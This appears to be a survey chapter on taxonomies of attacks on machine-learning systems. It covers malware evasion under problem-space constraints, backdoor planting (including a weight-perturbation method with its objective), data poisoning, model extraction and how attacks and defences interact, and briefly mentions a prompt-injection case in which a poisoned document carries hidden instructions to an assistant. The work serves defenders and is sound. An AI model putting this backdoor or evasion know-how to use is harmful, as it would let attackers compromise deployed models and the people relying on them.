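Researchers who study attacks on graphs often set a budget for how much the attacker can change. For example, *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (2026) gives the attacker one fake node and limits its edges and features. Some attackers also preserve the distribution of the number of edges per node so that the graph still looks normal.

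In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) describe such limits in a common way by asking which changes the attacker can make, what has to stay the same, whether the result would look plausible to a person, and whether it survives ordinary processing such as compression. The table applies these questions to one attack from each of five settings.

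| Setting | Available changes | What stays the same | Plausibility | Ordinary processing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | Pixel values from 0 to 255 | What the picture shows, through a limit on the norm | The same limit keeps the change hard to see | Not considered |
| Sound | Added noise | The original sound, through a limit on loudness | Resembles faint background noise | Survives MP3 compression but not playback over the air |
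| Text | Characters and words | The meaning, through similar characters or words | Few edits, checked with readers | Not considered |
| Windows program | Bytes added at the end | The existing code, which the attacker leaves alone | Not considered | Fails if someone strips the redundant bytes |
| Android app | Code copied from harmless apps | The malicious behaviour, since the new code never runs | Uses real code, and the app installs and starts | Survives removal of redundant code |

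### Why a tiny change can break a program

Goodfellow and colleagues' one-step method with ε = 1 raises or lowers each input value by 1. In a greyscale photograph, a pixel might go from 116 to 117, and nobody could see the difference.

Suppose the attacker does the same to the bytes of a Windows program. The first two bytes must be 77 and 90, the codes for the letters "MZ", so changing them to 78 and 91 stops Windows from running the file. Leaving those two bytes alone would not be enough, because changing other bytes can change what the program does. On ordinary PC processors, 116 can be an instruction to jump to another part of the program if two values are equal, while 117 means to jump if they are different. Ransomware that uses this instruction to skip files it has already encrypted would instead skip the files it has not encrypted.

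No byte has changed by more than 1, yet the program fails. The attacker could instead append thousands of arbitrary bytes to the file, and the program would usually run as before. A norm is therefore a poor guide to whether a change to a program is allowed. *Learning to Look Benign* (2026) uses a more suitable scale: an altered file may follow the format but not run, run without doing its original harm, or keep all its malicious functions. With the jump reversed, the ransomware might still run but not do what its author intended.

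Pierazzi and colleagues describe the difficulty mathematically. They call the set of real objects, such as programs, the problem space, and the set of number lists that the model works on the feature space. A function φ turns an object z into its features x = φ(z). An attacker may be able to calculate a change δ* to the features that would fool the model, but then needs a real program with the features x + δ*. For malware, φ usually has no inverse to produce one and no gradient to guide the search. A change T to the program also tends to bring in unwanted features, which they write as η:

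φ(T(z)) = x + δ* + η.

DREBIN, a detector of Android malware, records whether an app contains particular permissions, web addresses and components. If an attacker copies a screen from a harmless app, the code for that screen may need other components, some of which look suspicious. Removing features is even harder because, as *REPLICANT* (2026) explains, the malware may need the code that produces them. The image attacks that Pierazzi and colleagues examined had no side-effect features (η = 0).

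They prove that an attack on real objects can exist only if a successful attack on the features exists. The reverse holds if the attacker can produce every allowed feature change exactly by making some valid change to the object. Attackers can often do this with images, where they can set each pixel independently, but generally not with programs.

These obstacles did not protect DREBIN. Pierazzi and colleagues assumed full knowledge of the detector and collected pieces of code from harmless apps. They estimated all the features each piece would bring, then added to each malicious app the pieces that most reduced its malware score. The added code never ran because they placed it behind a condition that is always false, but automated analysis cannot easily resolve that condition. Using a dataset of about 170,000 apps, they produced an evasive version of every malicious app they attacked, excluding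 those on which their code-copying software crashed. This took a few minutes per app on average. They tested the altered apps only by installing and starting them, which would not reveal every broken function.

Network traffic must follow rules that an attack can break. Grini, Taheri and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks*, ran seven standard attacks on an intrusion detector using NSL-KDD, a public dataset of network connections. Each row has separate columns for the protocols TCP, UDP and ICMP, and exactly one of them must contain a 1. An attack that changes these columns independently can produce a connection that uses TCP and UDP at once. Up to 80.3% of the altered connections broke this or another rule. When Grini and colleagues kept only the valid connections, the measured harm to the detector fell by 52.49% to 99.84% for most attacks.

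Even a row that obeys these rules may not correspond to traffic anyone could send, because the filter checks a summary of the connection, not the packets. Nassiri et al. (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, changed features without checking whether valid packets could produce them, so they treat their evasion results as a weakness of the model rather than evidence of a practical attack.

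### The case for a separate cyber-security taxonomy

Rosenberg and colleagues argue that cyber security needs its own taxonomy because of differences like these. They cite the need to keep malware working, and also point out that many features cannot be changed by small amounts. Replacing the command *WriteFile* with *ReadFile* changes the operation, while replacing it with *RegSetValueEx* changes the medium from a file to the registry, so neither is obviously the smaller change. Programs also range from kilobytes to gigabytes, whereas image classifiers usually resize pictures to a fixed number of pixels.

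Their taxonomy, inspired by Barreno and colleagues' scheme, has seven categories: the attacker's goal, knowledge and access to training data, the phase attacked, the attack's targeting, the perturbed features and the attack's output. *Perturbed features* records what the attacker changes and in what format, such as strings of text inside a Windows program. *Output* separates feature-vector attacks, which produce only a list of numbers, from end-to-end attacks, which produce something an attacker can use, such as a working program.

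Rosenberg and colleagues' best argument is that some categories, namely perturbed features and output, are specific to cyber security. It makes sense to record the output of every attack, because most of the attacks on traffic anomaly detectors they reviewed produced only feature vectors, and the experiment by Grini and colleagues shows how badly such attacks can overstate the danger. But the distinction also applies in other domains. Pierazzi and colleagues use a similar one for images, sound and text, and Rosenberg and colleagues themselves divide attacks on face recognition into those that produce an image and those that produce a physical object. Perturbed features depend more on the domain, but there are too many for a fixed list, and one study they cite has 2,381.

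*The threat model matters more.* Attackers rarely know the design of a commercial malware detector, so Rosenberg and colleagues consider white-box attacks less valuable here than in other domains. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) adds a technical reason: without a gradient from the file to its features, the usual white-box methods do not work on real programs, and nearly all attacks on them are black-box. Pierazzi and colleagues' attack on DREBIN is an exception. These are good reasons to record the attacker's knowledge carefully, but Biggio and Roli's scheme already has an axis for it. Malware is also not the only domain where black-box attacks are more realistic, as Kamel and colleagues consider black-box access the closest match to deployed voice systems. Rosenberg and colleagues add a useful level, "transparent-box", for an attacker who knows the defences as well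 as the model, but it would be just as useful for images.

Rosenberg and colleagues include targeting as a category partly because it reveals research done in other domains but not in cyber security. Their example is the Trojan neural network, a model with a backdoor, which researchers had studied for image recognition. Finding such a gap requires sorting both literatures by the same categories, so this is an argument for a shared taxonomy.

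Some categories of attack matter more in one domain than in others. Rosenberg and colleagues argue that availability attacks are of limited use in most domains but very relevant to cyber security. Their example works much like the attack that made Polygraph block harmless traffic. This difference might justify dividing availability attacks more finely, but it does not require a new axis.

Malware researchers can also use the old categories. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2025) still sorts attacks by influence, security violation and specificity. Those axes don't record whether the altered malware works. Adding an axis for the attack's output to a general taxonomy, with different values for each domain, would record this and make malware attacks easier to compare with those on images or sound.

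### The same words with different meanings

Separate surveys have also led to separate vocabularies. The table compares three of them.

| | Serban and colleagues (images) | Rosenberg and colleagues (cyber security) | Kamel and colleagues (voice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Black-box" | The attacker can only query the system, but may see probabilities | The attacker sees only the predicted class; seeing scores makes the attack gray-box | The attacker sees only "accept" or "reject"; seeing scores makes the attack gray-box |
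| "Targeted" | The attacker wants one particular wrong class | The attacker wants a particular class ("label-targeted") or uses a trigger ("feature-targeted") | The attacker wants to pass as a particular user |
| "Imperceptible" or "small" | People barely notice the change; a norm usually measures it | "Small" has no clear meaning for many discrete features | Listeners do not notice the change; a norm or a model of hearing limits it |
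| Name for altering an input at the time of use | Attack with adversarial examples | Evasion attack | Adversarial attack |
| Name for a backdoor | Outside the survey's scope | Feature-targeted attack | Data poisoning |

An attack that estimates gradients from confidence scores is therefore black-box for Serban and colleagues and gray-box for the other two groups. Usage also varies within a domain. In *PEANUT* (2026), a "black-box" attacker of a graph network can see the numbers the model uses to represent each node. In *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks*, a "black-box" attacker cannot see the model's internals and can make only a limited number of queries. Comparing the success rates of two black-box attacks may mean comparing attackers with very different information.

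"Targeted" has other meanings too. In *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, a targeted attack changes the prediction for one chosen node, which is close to Barreno and colleagues' original sense. In *Learning to Look Benign*, the attacker wants malware to pass as a particular kind of harmless software, such as an office application. That goal differs from plain evasion only if the detector also distinguishes between kinds of harmless software.

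The term "imperceptible" makes sense for pictures or sounds that a person will see or hear. Grini and colleagues call it irrelevant to network data, which people do not perceive directly. *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* keeps the word for text, but its "imperceptibility threshold" limits a calculated distance between two passages, and a reader may still notice at once that a word has changed. Terms may also change between versions of the same framework. Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues (2025) published an extended version of the work on the problem space under the same title, which uses "absent artifacts" in place of robustness to ordinary processing.

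### The three test cases by domain

The backdoored download belongs to vision because the model takes images as input, and also to cyber security because Rosenberg and colleagues cover face recognition there. Within vision, Machado and colleagues have a class for attacks on training, but Serban and colleagues leave these attacks out. Sorting by domain therefore does poorly on exclusivity, and a single survey may also fail on coverage.

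The usual categories for text attacks describe ways to rewrite a passage so that it keeps its meaning but the model gets it wrong. The poisoned document contains text but does not fit these categories, because the attacker adds a new instruction and wants the model to understand it. It fits better among attacks on language models, where Tekeste and colleagues list prompt injection. If the attacker spoke the same instruction to a voice assistant, a survey of attacks on speech systems could also include it.

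The copied detector clearly belongs to malware detection. Rosenberg and colleagues' categories for goal, knowledge and phase describe its two steps much as the attacker's axes did. The category for perturbed features stays blank because the description omits what the attacker changed in the file. The evasion counts as end-to-end in the output category because the attacker finishes with a working malicious file. The axes in the previous section had no place to record this.

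## Surveys organised by the part of the system attacked

Some surveys and risk guides sort attacks by the part of the system they target. The usual classes are the training data, the learning algorithm, the stored weights, the input, the output or query interface, and the software and hardware around the model. These classes match things that a team running the system maintains. For a malware detector, these include a collection of labelled files, a training program, a file of weights and a server that answers queries. The same classes apply to systems that process photographs, speech or programs.

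"The part attacked" can mean the part the attacker acts on or the part the attack compromises. In evasion, the attacker changes the input and the model makes the mistake. In membership inference, the attacker queries the model to learn about the training data. Several disagreements between element-based schemes come from this ambiguity.

### From three classes to nine components

Breier, Baldwin and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Management Framework for Machine Learning Security*, offer a method for scoring an organisation's security. They divide attack techniques into three classes:

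- *Data attacks* alter the data that a model trains on or receives in use. They include poisoning, evasion and sponge attacks.
- *Model attacks* target the model itself. The examples all extract information: model extraction, membership inference and model inversion, in which the attacker recovers features of the data, such as a recognisable face.
- *Execution-environment attacks* target the software or hardware that runs the model, for instance by tampering with the storage that holds it.

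This division into three classes is easy to remember, but it groups evasion with poisoning. Evasion targets the live service and poisoning targets the training set, and the people responsible for each may have no contact with one another.

*An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues, 2020) divides a generic system much more finely, into nine components: raw data in the world, dataset assembly, datasets, learning algorithm, evaluation, inputs, model, inference algorithm and outputs. It comes from the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, a small group that studies how to design secure learning systems. The paper lists 78 risks, along with controls that could reduce some of them. Many of the risks are honest mistakes, such as using a test set that is too similar to the training set. Ten are system-wide risks, which arise between components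 or across the whole system. For example, an error may pass from the model into a larger decision process in a way nobody foresaw.

McGraw and colleagues sort deliberate attacks into a smaller grid of six classes. An attacker either manipulates the system or extracts information from it, and the target is the training data, the inputs or the model. They count membership inference as data extraction because the attacker learns about the training data, whereas Breier and colleagues class it as an attack on the model because the attacker queries the model.

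The grid mostly leaves out attacks on infrastructure. It also has no class for intercepting and changing the model's outputs, although McGraw and colleagues call an attack on the output the second most obvious direct attack. The longer list of risks includes this attack.

When a system keeps learning while in use, its inputs are hard to separate from its training data, and a message to a chatbot like Tay can be both. McGraw and colleagues distinguish the two attacks by their effects. Input manipulation changes how the model treats the malicious message, while data manipulation changes how it treats later ones. Someone could apply this rule after an incident, but might not be able to when the message first arrives.

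The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning published a second analysis, for large language models, in January 2024. According to the institute's *BIML Results*, the analysis adapts the earlier work to these models and lists 81 risks. In an interview with Rik Farrow for USENIX, a computing association, McGraw discussed the 23 risks inside what the institute calls the black box, the part of the system that the model's developer controls. Few companies can afford to build such a model, and a business that rents one cannot clean its training data, so the analysis makes suggestions to regulators about each of the 23 risks. McGraw compares disclosing a model's training data to listing the ingredients on a can of food.

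Other schemes add parts that matter more in recent systems. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Risk Taxonomy, Mitigation, and Assessment Benchmarks of Large Language Model Systems* (2024) summarises a framework by Cui and colleagues, who divide a language-model system into input, model, toolchain and output, with 12 risks across them. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, divide AI systems into learned models, specialised data, software infrastructure, run-time environments and hardware. They argue that an attacker who already has access to the computers often finds it easier to tamper with an AI system directly than to calculate adversarial examples.

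In one of their cases, from late 2022, someone uploaded a malicious package with the same name as a component of PyTorch, a popular tool for building models. The standard installer installed the malicious copy instead of the real one, and the copy collected usernames and files from the machines that ran it. The attack harmed people who build models but didn't change any model, so it has a clear place only in a scheme that includes the surrounding software.

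### Surveys of a single attack

A survey of one type of attack can go into more detail, but it has to define where that type ends. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, cover only attacks through training data. They classify poisoning in seven ways, including by what the attacker alters: the labels, the inputs (with labels that still look right) or both. They exclude defences, evasion and "model attacks", which change a model's parameters or structure or add hidden functions. Model attacks in this sense are forms of tampering, whereas the examples that Breier and colleagues give under the same name are all forms of spying.

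Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Learning*, instead define their subject by its result, so they include every way of planting a backdoor. They separate backdoors from evasion because an evasion attacker leaves training alone and usually has to query the model many times to compute a change to the input, whereas a backdoor attacker knows the trigger in advance. They also separate backdoors from poisoning that makes the model less accurate in general and from poisoning that makes it fail on particular unaltered inputs. A backdoor normally responds to an input that someone has altered by adding the trigger.

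That last distinction does not always hold. Li and colleagues also describe semantic backdoors, where the trigger is something already in the scene. If an attacker mislabels all the green cars in a training set, the model will then misclassify unaltered pictures of green cars. This looks much like the second kind of poisoning. They differ only in degree, since the poisoner chooses particular pictures while the backdoor attacker chooses a feature that many pictures share.

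Both surveys include backdoors made by poisoning, the most common kind. Zhao and colleagues treat them as one possible goal of data poisoning, while Li and colleagues treat them as backdoor attacks that use poisoned data. Adding up the attacks in the two surveys would therefore count them twice.

A survey of model extraction needs to distinguish copying a model from learning about its training data. Smith and Ingram's definition covers both, because it includes attempts to extract training data. McGraw and colleagues restrict model extraction to copying the model's behaviour or parameters. The narrower definition is more useful, because copying mainly harms the company that paid for the model, while a leak of training data harms the people the data describes. Membership inference belongs with the attacks that learn about training data.

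Attacks that reconstruct a face from a face recogniser are harder to classify. Smith and Ingram describe them as theft of training data. McGraw and colleagues put them under input extraction because the attacker works back from the model's outputs to an input. A survey limited to membership inference could leave them out because the attacker recovers a face rather than starting with a known record.

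### Four ways to plant a backdoor

Li and colleagues describe the attacker who poisons data as choosing a trigger t and weights w to

minimise R_s + λ₁ · R_b + λ₂ · R_p.

R_s is the model's error rate on clean examples. R_b is how often an input with the trigger fails to get the label the attacker wants, and R_p is how often a person or a program would notice the alteration. The two λ values set how much the attacker cares about R_b and R_p. The first two terms depend only on what the finished model does, so any method that makes both of them small produces a working backdoor. Li and colleagues describe methods that act on four different parts:

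- *Training data*: the attacker adds examples that contain the trigger, as Gu and colleagues did.
- *Training process*: the attacker changes how the training program calculates the loss, or leaves every example unaltered and presents them in a chosen order.
- *Finished weights*: the attacker edits the stored numbers. Rakin and colleagues planted a backdoor in an image classifier by flipping 84 of its 88 million bits.
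- *Structure*: the attacker adds a part to the model. Tang and colleagues inserted a small network, already trained to respond to the trigger, that can be combined with any neural network.

Garg, Goel and Kumar (2020), in *Can Adversarial Weight Perturbations Inject Neural Backdoors?*, combined the first and third methods. They assumed that the attacker can download a finished model and also has its training data. The attacker copies each training example, adds the trigger T to the copy and labels it with the chosen class y_T. Starting from the original weights w, the attacker trains new weights w′ to

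minimise C(f_w′(x + T), y_T) + λ · C(f_w′(x), f_w(x)), with |w′ᵢ − wᵢ| ≤ ε for every weight i.

C is the loss. The first term trains the response to the trigger, and the second keeps the model's other answers close to those of the original. If a training step moves a weight more than ε from its original value, the attacker moves it back to the limit. The attacker can then post the altered model on an imitation website, or break into the real site and replace the file.

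In one experiment, the original model classified 79.96% of film reviews correctly. With ε = 0.01, the altered model gave the attacker's label to 92.48% of reviews containing the trigger word, but its accuracy on ordinary reviews fell to 75.77%. With ε = 0.1, it gave the attacker's label to every review containing the trigger word, and its accuracy on ordinary reviews was 78.87%, about one percentage point below the original, so a user who had never tested the original would have little reason to suspect anything.

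The attacker in this experiment poisons data only on their own computer, so the original developer's training data stays clean. Li and colleagues cite the paper twice, once among attacks that use poisoned data and once among attacks on weights.

### What to call it

An element-based scheme should file a backdoor under the first part of the defender's system that the attacker changed, and record "backdoor" separately as the effect. Garg and colleagues' attack then belongs under stored weights, because the attacker replaced the developer's weights file without touching the developer's data. If an attacker instead adds poisoned pictures to a dataset the developer uses, the attack belongs under training data, even if the two models give the same answer to every test. A company that downloads a backdoored model should file the attack under stored weights, because the backdoor arrived in the weights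 and the company may never find out how it was made.

Classifying attacks by the part of the system attacked spreads backdoors across several classes, although a method that searches a finished model for triggers may work regardless of how the attacker inserted them. A supplier and its customer may also classify the same attack differently. Putting every backdoor in one class would avoid both problems, and nobody would need to know how a backdoor was inserted to classify it. But an engineer who reads only "backdoor" would not know whether to clean a dataset, secure the training computers or check a download.

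That information matters more, because the options for defence depend on what came from outside. Li and colleagues compare three situations:

| What the user gets from outside | What the attacker can change | What the user can still control |
|---|---|---|
| A dataset | Training data | Data, training, model and inputs |
| A training service | Training data and training process | Finished model and inputs |
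| A finished model | Training data, training process and model | Inputs, and the model if the user has the file |

An attack designed for one row also works in the rows below it, and a defence designed for that row also works in the rows above. A user who gets only a dataset from outside can remove suspicious examples before training, but one who queries someone else's model over the internet can do little except check or alter the inputs.

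### Owners and defences

Sorting by element helps an engineer see who is responsible for a weakness and where to put a defence. The defences in this table come from McGraw and colleagues and from Smith and Ingram. The owners listed are typical, but in a small company one person may fill several of these roles.

| Element | Usual owner | A defence that belongs there |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Data team or dataset supplier | Keep a record of changes and look for outliers |
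| Learning algorithm | Machine-learning engineers | Lock the training settings |
| Stored weights | Whoever publishes or stores the model | Sign the file and check the signature before loading it |
| Input | Team that runs the live service | Use several different sensors, which are harder to control at once |
| Output or query interface | Team that designs the service | Limit the detail in each answer |
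| Surrounding software and hardware | IT security team | Keep development and live systems apart |

RAND, a US research organisation, uses the Berryville classes in a similar way when it lists input validation as a measure against input manipulation.

A defence that protects the part of the system under attack may still miss the attack. A digital signature shows that a file is the one its publisher released, so it would reveal that an attacker had replaced the file on the publisher's website, but not that the publisher had put a backdoor in it. Smith and Ingram report that more than 100 malicious models were found in early 2024 on Hugging Face, a public repository, in files that could run harmful code when loaded. Loading a file in a mode that blocks such code protects the computer but does not remove a backdoor in the model's weights.

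Defences can also make a system worse. McGraw and colleagues warn that withholding confidence scores makes a system much harder for people to use correctly. The owner of the query interface has to weigh this against how much the scores help attackers.

### The three test cases by element

| Test case | Element | Who can act |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored download | Stored weights | The supplier, or the company before it installs the model |
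| Poisoned document | Input | The team that decides what the assistant may read and send |
| Copied detector: making the copy | Query interface | The team that sets query limits |
| Copied detector: evading the original | Input | The team that maintains the detector |

In the case of the backdoored download, the visitor's picture is also an input, but the model would not have opened the door without the earlier tampering. Classifying the attack under stored weights draws attention to the supplier and the company's checks on downloads, which the axes describing the attacker leave out. It could also lead the company to neglect the camera, where it could still look for triggers if it cannot trust the model.

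People could reasonably disagree about which part of the system the poisoned document attacks. It reaches the model as an input, but Smith and Ingram discuss a similar flaw in Microsoft 365's Copilot under specialised data, because the assistant used documents to guide its answers. The 2020 Berryville list has no entry for prompt injection. Its closest match is the system-wide risk that a system may confuse data with commands, which describes the cause better than any single component does. The defence may also belong in the surrounding software, which controls whether the assistant can send messages to outside addresses. Without that permission, the hidden instructions would have much less effect.

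The copied detector again appears in two unconnected rows, although McGraw and colleagues note in their description of model extraction that extraction may enable white-box attacks.

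## How attacks and defences affect one another

The attacker's axes and the list of elements both leave the two steps of the copied-detector attack unconnected. Researchers have found many connections between attacks and defences, and most are of four kinds:

- *Enabling*: one attack gives the attacker knowledge or data that another attack can use.
- *Amplifying*: one attack changes the model so that another attack works better on it.
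- *Shared mechanism*: two attacks work for the same reason, so a method or defence for one may carry over to the other.
- *Side effect*: a defence against one attack makes a different attack, or a different defence, stronger or weaker.

Enabling and amplifying attacks are easy to confuse. In Biggio and Roli's notation, an enabling attack improves the attacker's knowledge, θ, without changing the model. An amplifying attack changes the trained weights, w*, but may not add to a later attacker's knowledge.

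### What a stolen model makes possible

In 2017, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues showed that copying a model can help an attacker evade it, by using a substitute model to fool a remote classifier. Adversarial examples carry over from the substitute to the original because models trained on the same task tend to make similar mistakes. They carry over better when the substitute imitates the original more closely.

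In *Colluding Adversaries in Machine Learning Pipelines* (2026), Duddu, He and colleagues study such links by imagining two attackers with different aims. One queries a classifier many times to find an adversarial example and usually discards the answers to failed attempts. The other wants to copy the classifier and could train on those answers, so the two could trade data or share the cost. Evasion can therefore help extraction, as well as the other way round. One person could also carry out both attacks, as in the copied-detector case.

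One way to predict which attacks on a trained model help each other is to compare what each attack produces with what the others need. Many of these attacks use a shadow model, which the attacker trains to behave like the target and practises attacks on. Building a good shadow model requires data that resembles the target's training data, and knowing the target's structure helps.

| Attack | What the attacker gains |
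|---|---|
| Evasion | Adversarial examples, which show where the model's decisions change |
| Model extraction | A model that behaves like the target, and sometimes the target's structure |
| Membership inference | Records known to be in the training data |
| Data reconstruction (recovering training records) | Approximate copies of training records |
| Attribute inference (finding a hidden trait, such as a person's race) | After many records, an estimate of the make-up of the training data |
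| Distribution inference (finding a property of the whole training set) | The make-up of the training data, such as the share of women |

Everything in the right-hand column helps to build a better shadow model, so the method predicts that each of the six attacks helps the other five, which makes 30 ordered pairs. Earlier studies covered 12 of these pairs, and Duddu, He and colleagues tested four more. Because the method predicts that one attack helps the other in every pair, it can't show a defender which pairs matter. The sizes of the measured effects are more useful for that.

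Duddu, He and colleagues first tested distribution inference, in which an attacker tries to learn, for example, whether 45% or 55% of the people in a set of training photographs are men. The attacker trains shadow models for each possibility, trains a second program to tell the two groups of models apart, and applies this program to the target. The researchers compared shadow models trained independently with shadow models extracted from the target. In three further tests, they replaced part of the attacker's data with records reconstructed from the target's training set. CelebA and UTKFace contain photographs of faces, and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small pictures of objects.

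| First attack | Second attack | Data | Result without the first attack | Result with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model extraction | Distribution inference, 45% or 55% | CelebA | 70.0% correct | 99.0% correct |
| Model extraction | Distribution inference, 45% or 55% | UTKFace | 55.0% correct | 93.0% correct |
| Data reconstruction | Distribution inference, 50% or 90% | CelebA | 63.4% correct | 87.7% correct |
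| Data reconstruction | Distribution inference, 50% or 90% | UTKFace | 60.3% correct | 75.3% correct |
| Data reconstruction | Attribute inference | CelebA | Score of 69.3 | Score of 74.0 |
| Data reconstruction | Attribute inference | UTKFace | Score of 62.9 | Score of 67.4 |
| Data reconstruction | Membership inference | CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 1.5% and 2.5% of members found | 3.5% and 2.8% of members found |

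The attribute-inference score is the area under the ROC curve, where guessing scores 50 and a perfect attack scores 100. The extraction figures are for shadow models with the same structure as the target. With a different structure, the attack was still right 98.0% of the time on CelebA and 91.5% on UTKFace, so the attacker hardly needed to know the target's structure.

The effect on membership inference is much weaker. The test fixed the false-positive rate at 0.01, at which guessing would find 1% of members. Of the 1,000 members tested, the number found rose from 15 to 35 on one dataset and from 25 to 28 on the other. The figures in the table are for an attacker who replaced half the data. Replacing 75% gave worse results, perhaps because errors in the reconstructed records added up.

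These links also depend on what the second attacker already has. An attacker doesn't need a copy of the target if they have white-box access to it, or reconstructed training data if they hold all the originals. The reconstruction in these tests assumed white-box access, which an attacker might have in federated learning, where several parties train one model together and can see its gradients. The results therefore apply when a first attacker with white-box access passes data to a second attacker without it.

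### Poisoning that makes a model leak

Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues demonstrated amplification in *Truth Serum* (2022) by showing that someone who poisons part of a training set can make the trained model reveal more about other people's records in it. Anyone who later queries the model can exploit this leak, even if they did not poison the data.

A measure of memorisation helps to explain this. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2024), in *Unintended Interactions among Machine Learning Defenses and Risks*, measure how far a model has memorised record i, with input xᵢ and label yᵢ, as

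mem(i) = Pr[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ when i is in the training data] − Pr[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ when i is left out].

Suppose a model gets a typical record right 95% of the time when it has trained on that record and 90% of the time when it has not. The difference, mem(i), is 0.05, so the model's answer reveals little about whether the record was in the training data. Now suppose an attacker adds similar records with wrong labels. The model might then get the real record right 70% of the time if it trained on that record and only 10% of the time if it did not. This raises mem(i) to 0.60 and makes a correct answer good evidence of membership. These numbers are illustrative, but the published attacks do add mislabelled records. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan report that these attacks can increase leaks without reducing the model's accuracy, in which case the owner would see nothing wrong in an ordinary test.

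There is more evidence for amplification by poisoning than for most other links. Duddu, He and colleagues found 28 papers on poisoning that strengthens a later attack or increases unfair treatment of some groups. Five concern membership inference, three attribute inference, five distribution inference and seven data reconstruction, with some papers covering more than one. Another three found that poisoning makes evasion easier.

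No earlier work had tested whether poisoning a model helps someone copy it, an attack known as extraction. Duddu, He and colleagues predicted that it would not, because poisoning adds unusual examples that the copy may fail to learn. They put backdoors in models trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, then copied them with between 2,500 and 25,000 queries. On CIFAR-100 with 25,000 queries, the copy of the clean model was 56.1% accurate and agreed with the original on 66.6% of test pictures. With 5% of the training data poisoned, these figures fell to 34.8% and 40.1%, which they take as confirmation of their prediction.

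The poison also damaged the original model, which makes the result less clear. The original's accuracy fell from 62.2% to 33.7%. The lower agreement does suggest that the poisoned model was harder to imitate, but the attacker's copy was still slightly more accurate than the poisoned original, whereas the clean copy had been about six points less accurate than its original. The amount of poison is also unclear, because the paper's text gives a range of 0.05% to 0.2% and its results table gives 5% to 20%. The higher range fits the loss of accuracy better.

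### Adversarial examples as poison

Biggio and Roli's formula treats evasion and poisoning as versions of one problem. In 2021, Fowl and colleagues connected the two more directly by showing that adversarial examples made for evasion also work as poison. They altered training pictures so that an existing model would misclassify them, and kept the original labels. Suppose a picture of a dog contains faint patterns that models associate with cats but is still labelled "dog". A new model trained on many such pictures learns to associate cat patterns with dogs, and then does badly on ordinary photographs.

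If two attacks work in the same way, a defence against one may help against the other. Adversarial training makes a model rely less on faint patterns that an attacker can easily change, so it should also weaken poison that depends on them. However, Duddu, Szyller and Asokan report that Wen and colleagues reduced an adversarially trained model's accuracy with poison designed to alter the sturdier features it relies on. Methods that remove outliers from training data to defend against poisoning can also help to detect adversarial examples during use, since these too differ from normal data.

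Developers can also use attack techniques to prove that they own a model. They can give the model a watermark, which is often a backdoor whose trigger only they know. If a suspect model responds to the trigger, it probably came from the developer's model. Fingerprinting identifies a model by a distinctive pattern in its behaviour, without changing the model. Some fingerprints are adversarial examples that fool the original and its copies but not independently trained models. Both the backdoors and the adversarial examples rely on weaknesses that someone else may be trying to remove.

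### Side effects of defences

In 2019, Song, Shokri and Mittal found that adversarial training can make membership inference easier. An adversarially trained model has to get small alterations of each training record right, as well as the record itself, so each record affects more of the model's behaviour. This increases the difference between its answers on training records and on new ones, which membership inference uses.

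Duddu, Szyller and Asokan describe two later refinements. A model with more parameters leaks more because it has more room to memorise. Hayes and colleagues also proved that a larger training set reduces overfitting and so reduces the leak. Adversarial training may therefore harm privacy less at a company with plenty of data than at one with little.

Duddu, Szyller and Asokan conjecture that side effects of this kind arise from overfitting, which they measure as the gap between a model's training and test accuracy, and from memorisation of single records, as defined above. A model can have one without the other. In a small synthetic example, they produced memorisation without overfitting by moving training points of different classes closer together while keeping the test points easy to separate.

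They track eight factors that affect these two properties. For each defence, they record whether each factor rises or falls as the defence becomes more effective, and for each attack, whether the risk rises or falls as the factor increases. If the two directions match, the defence should increase the risk, and if they differ, it should reduce it. The table applies this method to adversarial training and membership inference, where + means that two quantities rise together and − means that one rises as the other falls.

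| Factor | Adversarial training | Membership inference | Expected effect on the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the training set | + | − | Lower |
| Length of the tail (how many classes have few examples) | − | + | Lower |
| Number of input attributes | No link listed | No link listed | None |
| Reliance on stable attributes, which stay informative when the data changes | + | − | Lower |
| Smoothness of the loss as the input changes | + | No link listed | None |
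| Difference in behaviour between training records and others | + | + | Higher |
| Distance from training records to the decision boundary | + | − | Lower |
| Number of parameters | + | + | Higher |

Four factors point to a lower risk and two to a higher one, but in experiments the risk was higher. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan's method predicts this correctly because they let an expert decide which factor dominates. They argue that most inference attacks exploit differences in behaviour, so that factor should outweigh the others. This is reasonable, but just counting the factors on each side would give the wrong prediction. They present the method as a guideline and say that the factors interact too intricately for an exact algorithm.

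### A table of defences and risks

Duddu, Szyller and Asokan also surveyed earlier work on seven defences and eight risks, which makes 56 pairs. Besides the attacks already described, the risks include discriminatory behaviour, meaning that a model treats some groups worse than others. They found no earlier work on 14 pairs. Four more entries, on watermarks and privacy attacks, rest on an analogy: watermarks resemble the mislabelled records that make models leak, so they may have the same effect. Some of the pairs with better evidence are surprising:

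- *Adversarial training* makes data reconstruction and distribution inference easier. It also makes a model easier to copy, possibly because the model gives the same answer to similar inputs and the attacker needs fewer queries.
- *Outlier removal* can expose people who were safe before. Carlini and colleagues removed the records most vulnerable to membership inference and retrained the model, which then memorised other records instead.
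- *Differential privacy* can make evasion easier because it leaves training records closer to the decision boundary. Bu and Zhang found that models trained this way can be robust with suitable settings. Differential privacy also tends to reduce accuracy most for groups with little data.
- *Explanations*, which show how much each part of an input influenced an answer, make extraction and membership inference easier because they reveal more about the model.

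The last two matter to anyone who thinks more privacy or openness has no drawbacks. For example, a bank that publishes explanations of its loan decisions may make its model easier to copy, even if no one attacks the explanations themselves.

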